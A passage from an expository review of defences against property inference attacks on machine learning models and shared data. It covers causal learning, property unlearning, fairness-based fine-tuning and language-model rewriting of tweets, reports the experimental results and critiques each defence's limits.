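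The second and third effects were clearest when the attacker had to estimate a number. When the attacker only had to choose between two options, both attacks were almost perfect however well the model fitted, and the attack on weights was perfect at every training set size. Hartmann and colleagues also imitated a "wrong form" by stopping training early, which isn't quite the same as choosing an unsuitable model.

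The remedies can work against one another. When women and men follow different rules, a better model form or more data increases the leak. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise owners to address the first two causes before collecting more data.

For the first cause, they recommend causal learning, which tries to use only the inputs that bring about the outcome. For instance, severe illness leads to a long hospital stay, which leads to a large bill. If several hospitals with different billing practices pool their records, a model that uses bills to estimate stays will depend on which hospitals took part. A model that uses only severity avoids this dependence, provided that severity has the same effect at every hospital.

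In the experiment, four parties contributed 512 records each, and the attacker tried to tell whether the fourth party's records were in the training data. Attacks were much less accurate against a network given only the cause than against one also given the consequence. The researchers also tried invariant risk minimisation, a training method that searches for relationships that hold for every party and does not require anyone to specify which input is the cause. It protected almost as well against the attack on weights, but less well against the attack on outputs. The drawback was lower accuracy on data like the training data, where the consequence is a useful clue.

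In the hospital example, sex affects the length of stay, so the causal remedy is to add sex as an input. A model that fits separate slopes for women and men finds 2 and 3 days regardless of the share of women in the data. But in the earlier tests on pooled census and health records, models that received sex as an input leaked slightly more than those that did not.

### Property unlearning

Ganju and colleagues suggested that an owner could try to disguise a trained model by rescaling its neurons. In a network with ReLU activations, 1 × ReLU(2x − 1) and 0.5 × ReLU(4x − 2) are always equal, so the owner can change the weights without changing any prediction. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this does not protect against attacks that use the model's outputs, and an attacker may get around it by randomly rescaling the shadow models too.

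Property unlearning, which Stock and colleagues introduced in *Lessons Learned*, changes the weights with a particular attack in mind.

1. The owner trains shadow models and a set-based meta-classifier, just as an attacker would.
2. The owner applies the meta-classifier to the real model. It might assign 92.3% to one property and 7.7% to the other.
3. The owner calculates how each of the model's weights affects this answer and moves the weights slightly in the direction that brings it closer to 50% each.
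4. If the answer improves, the owner keeps the change. Otherwise, the owner undoes it and tries a step half as large.
5. The owner repeats the last two steps until the meta-classifier can no longer decide.

This usually took between 2 and 20 rounds, and no more than about 30 seconds. The tests covered three properties: whether a data set of handwritten digits contained added noise, whether census data had equal numbers of men and women or twice as many men, and whether face photos showed only white people or none. The meta-classifiers were at least 99.3% accurate beforehand and could not identify the property afterwards. On average, the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on their own tasks.

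But the owner had defeated only one meta-classifier. In a second experiment, on the digits, Stock and colleagues treated 200 models against 15 meta-classifiers in turn and tested them with five others. After the first treatment, these five still identified the property for most models. After about ten, their average answer was close to the target of 50%, but individual answers were still far above or below it. Even after all 15 treatments, some meta-classifiers were right about most or all of the 200 models, while others were consistently wrong.

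To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each input contributed to the decisions of two meta-classifiers trained on the same shadow models. The two relied on noticeably different weights, so hiding the property from one could easily leave it detectable by the other. Property unlearning thus resembles an adversarial example, because it fools one classifier without removing the information.

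Stock and colleagues suspect that no treatment after training can remove a property without badly damaging the model. Their evidence is mixed. In t-SNE plots of the shadow models' weights, distance from the centre was enough to identify the property 86.7% of the time for digits and 72.0% for faces. For census data, the plot showed no separation, although the meta-classifier was 99.3% accurate.

They also tried altering the data before training. The table shows the attack's accuracy in percent and the change in the target model's accuracy in percentage points.

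| Data | Change to the training data | Attack before | Attack after | Change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random noise on every pixel | 100 | 51 | −1.3 |
| Faces | Random noise on every pixel | 86.5 | 52 | −13 |
| Faces | Scattered black and white pixels | 86.5 | 53 | −4.4 |
| Faces | Mirrored photos | 86.5 | 76.5 | +3.1 |
| Census | Artificial records modelled on the real ones | 91.5 | 61.5 | −1.4 to −3.5 |

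These results look better than those for property unlearning, but the attacker's shadow models were trained on unaltered data. The attack may have failed only because the shadow models no longer resembled the target. Stock and colleagues expect an attacker who alters the shadow data in the same way to do better, but they did not test this. Another of their results supports that suspicion. Removing the sensitive attribute from the census data cut the attack's accuracy to 63.5%, whereas leaving out sex in the multi-party tests lowered it by only two points.

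### Fair fine-tuning

Naidu proposes to hide the property by making the model treat groups alike. The method uses a fairness standard called equalised odds, which requires a model to be right and wrong equally often for each group, separately for each true answer. If Y is the true answer and Ŷ is the model's prediction, the violation is

Δ = max over y of |Pr(Ŷ = 1 | women, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | men, Y = y)|.

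Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will have a long stay. Among patients who have one, it predicts correctly for 80% of the women and 90% of the men. Among the rest, it wrongly predicts a long stay for 15% of the women and 20% of the men. The differences are 10 and 5 percentage points, so Δ = 0.10.

Naidu's theorem states that the attacker's advantage is at most Δ × W, where W measures how much the two candidate training sets differ in composition:

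W = Σ Pr(Y = y) × |change in the share of women among records with Y = y|.

If one candidate set is 30% women and the other is 70% women for both outcomes, W is 0.4 and the bound is 0.04. If one set contains only women and the other only men, W is 1.

The proof doesn't establish this for the attack as the game defines it, because it only limits how much a single model's rate of positive predictions can differ between two populations. The attacker has to tell apart models trained on different data. Suppose a model trained mostly on women detects 80% of long stays in both sexes, with a 10% false-alarm rate, and one trained mostly on men detects 90% in both sexes, with a 20% false-alarm rate. Both satisfy equalised odds, so the bound is zero, yet an attacker with shadow models could easily distinguish them.

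The owner first trains the model on one group, then fine-tunes it on the other, mixing in some of the original records to keep the model accurate on them. Fine-tuning minimises the usual loss plus λΔ, where Δ is the fairness violation and λ sets its weight. Naidu tested this on models that started with only one group. The table gives the accuracy gap between the groups and Δ, both in percentage points. Naidu treats a gap below 10 points as undetectable.

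| Data | First group, then second | Gap before | Gap after | Δ before | Δ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Men, women | 14.3 | 2.5 | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| Census income | White, non-white | 15.3 | 3.7 | 78.6 | 5.5 |
| Reoffending | African-American, Caucasian | 2.0 | 3.4 | 37.5 | 15.4 |
| Credit | Men, women | 14.0 | 6.0 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Face photos | White, non-white | 7.1 | 5.5 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
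| Online biographies | Men, women | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

The gap shrank in every case except reoffending, where it was already small. Accuracy on the original group fell from 79.7% to 71.1% in the second census test but hardly changed on the credit data.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the added records. In the first census test, fine-tuning without a fairness penalty reduced the gap from 14.3 to 4.2 points, and adding the penalty reduced it only a little further, to 2.5. A much heavier penalty (λ = 5) cut Δ to 1.3 but raised the gap to 10.8. This can happen because accuracy also depends on how common the outcome is in each group, which equalised odds does not change.

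The gap is also a poor measure of safety. When Naidu mixed the groups, the gap never exceeded 1.6 points for training sets with between 50% and 90% men, even without a defence, which would imply that those models needed no protection. But the divergence attack of Suri and colleagues distinguished such mixtures on other census data with about 83% average accuracy. Naidu did not test meta-classifiers, but expects fairness to weaken them too, since they exploit differences between groups. The two perfectly fair models in the example above show why fairness may not weaken them.

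### Rewriting text before sharing it

An owner who shares a collection of text gives the attacker the records directly, so there is no model to adjust. Even if the owner deletes the records with the sensitive property, other features correlated with it still reveal it. *QuanText*, from September 2026, proposes changing the proportions of all these features together. For a collection of political tweets, the owner uses public data to list possible mixes of topic, stance and sentiment. The owner then picks one at random from those closest to the real mix, and a language model rewrites the tweets to match it.

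The protection depends on how large a share of the candidates the owner picks from. In a test on the share of tweets about abortion, the attacker's average error was about 1 percentage point when the owner picked from the nearest twelfth of the candidates, and about 10 points when the owner picked from the nearest half. The wider choice also lowered a combined score for the text's usefulness from 0.85 to 0.77.

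There is also a theoretical limit on how much the shared text can help an attacker guess the exact secret. With a single feature and a choice from half of the candidates, the chance of a correct guess can at most double. With the three features of the tweets, the limit grows to a factor of 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 could rise to about 20%. These limits assume that the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that writing style reveals nothing about content. However high the usefulness score, anyone who uses the shared tweets to study how common an opinion is will get the wrong answer.
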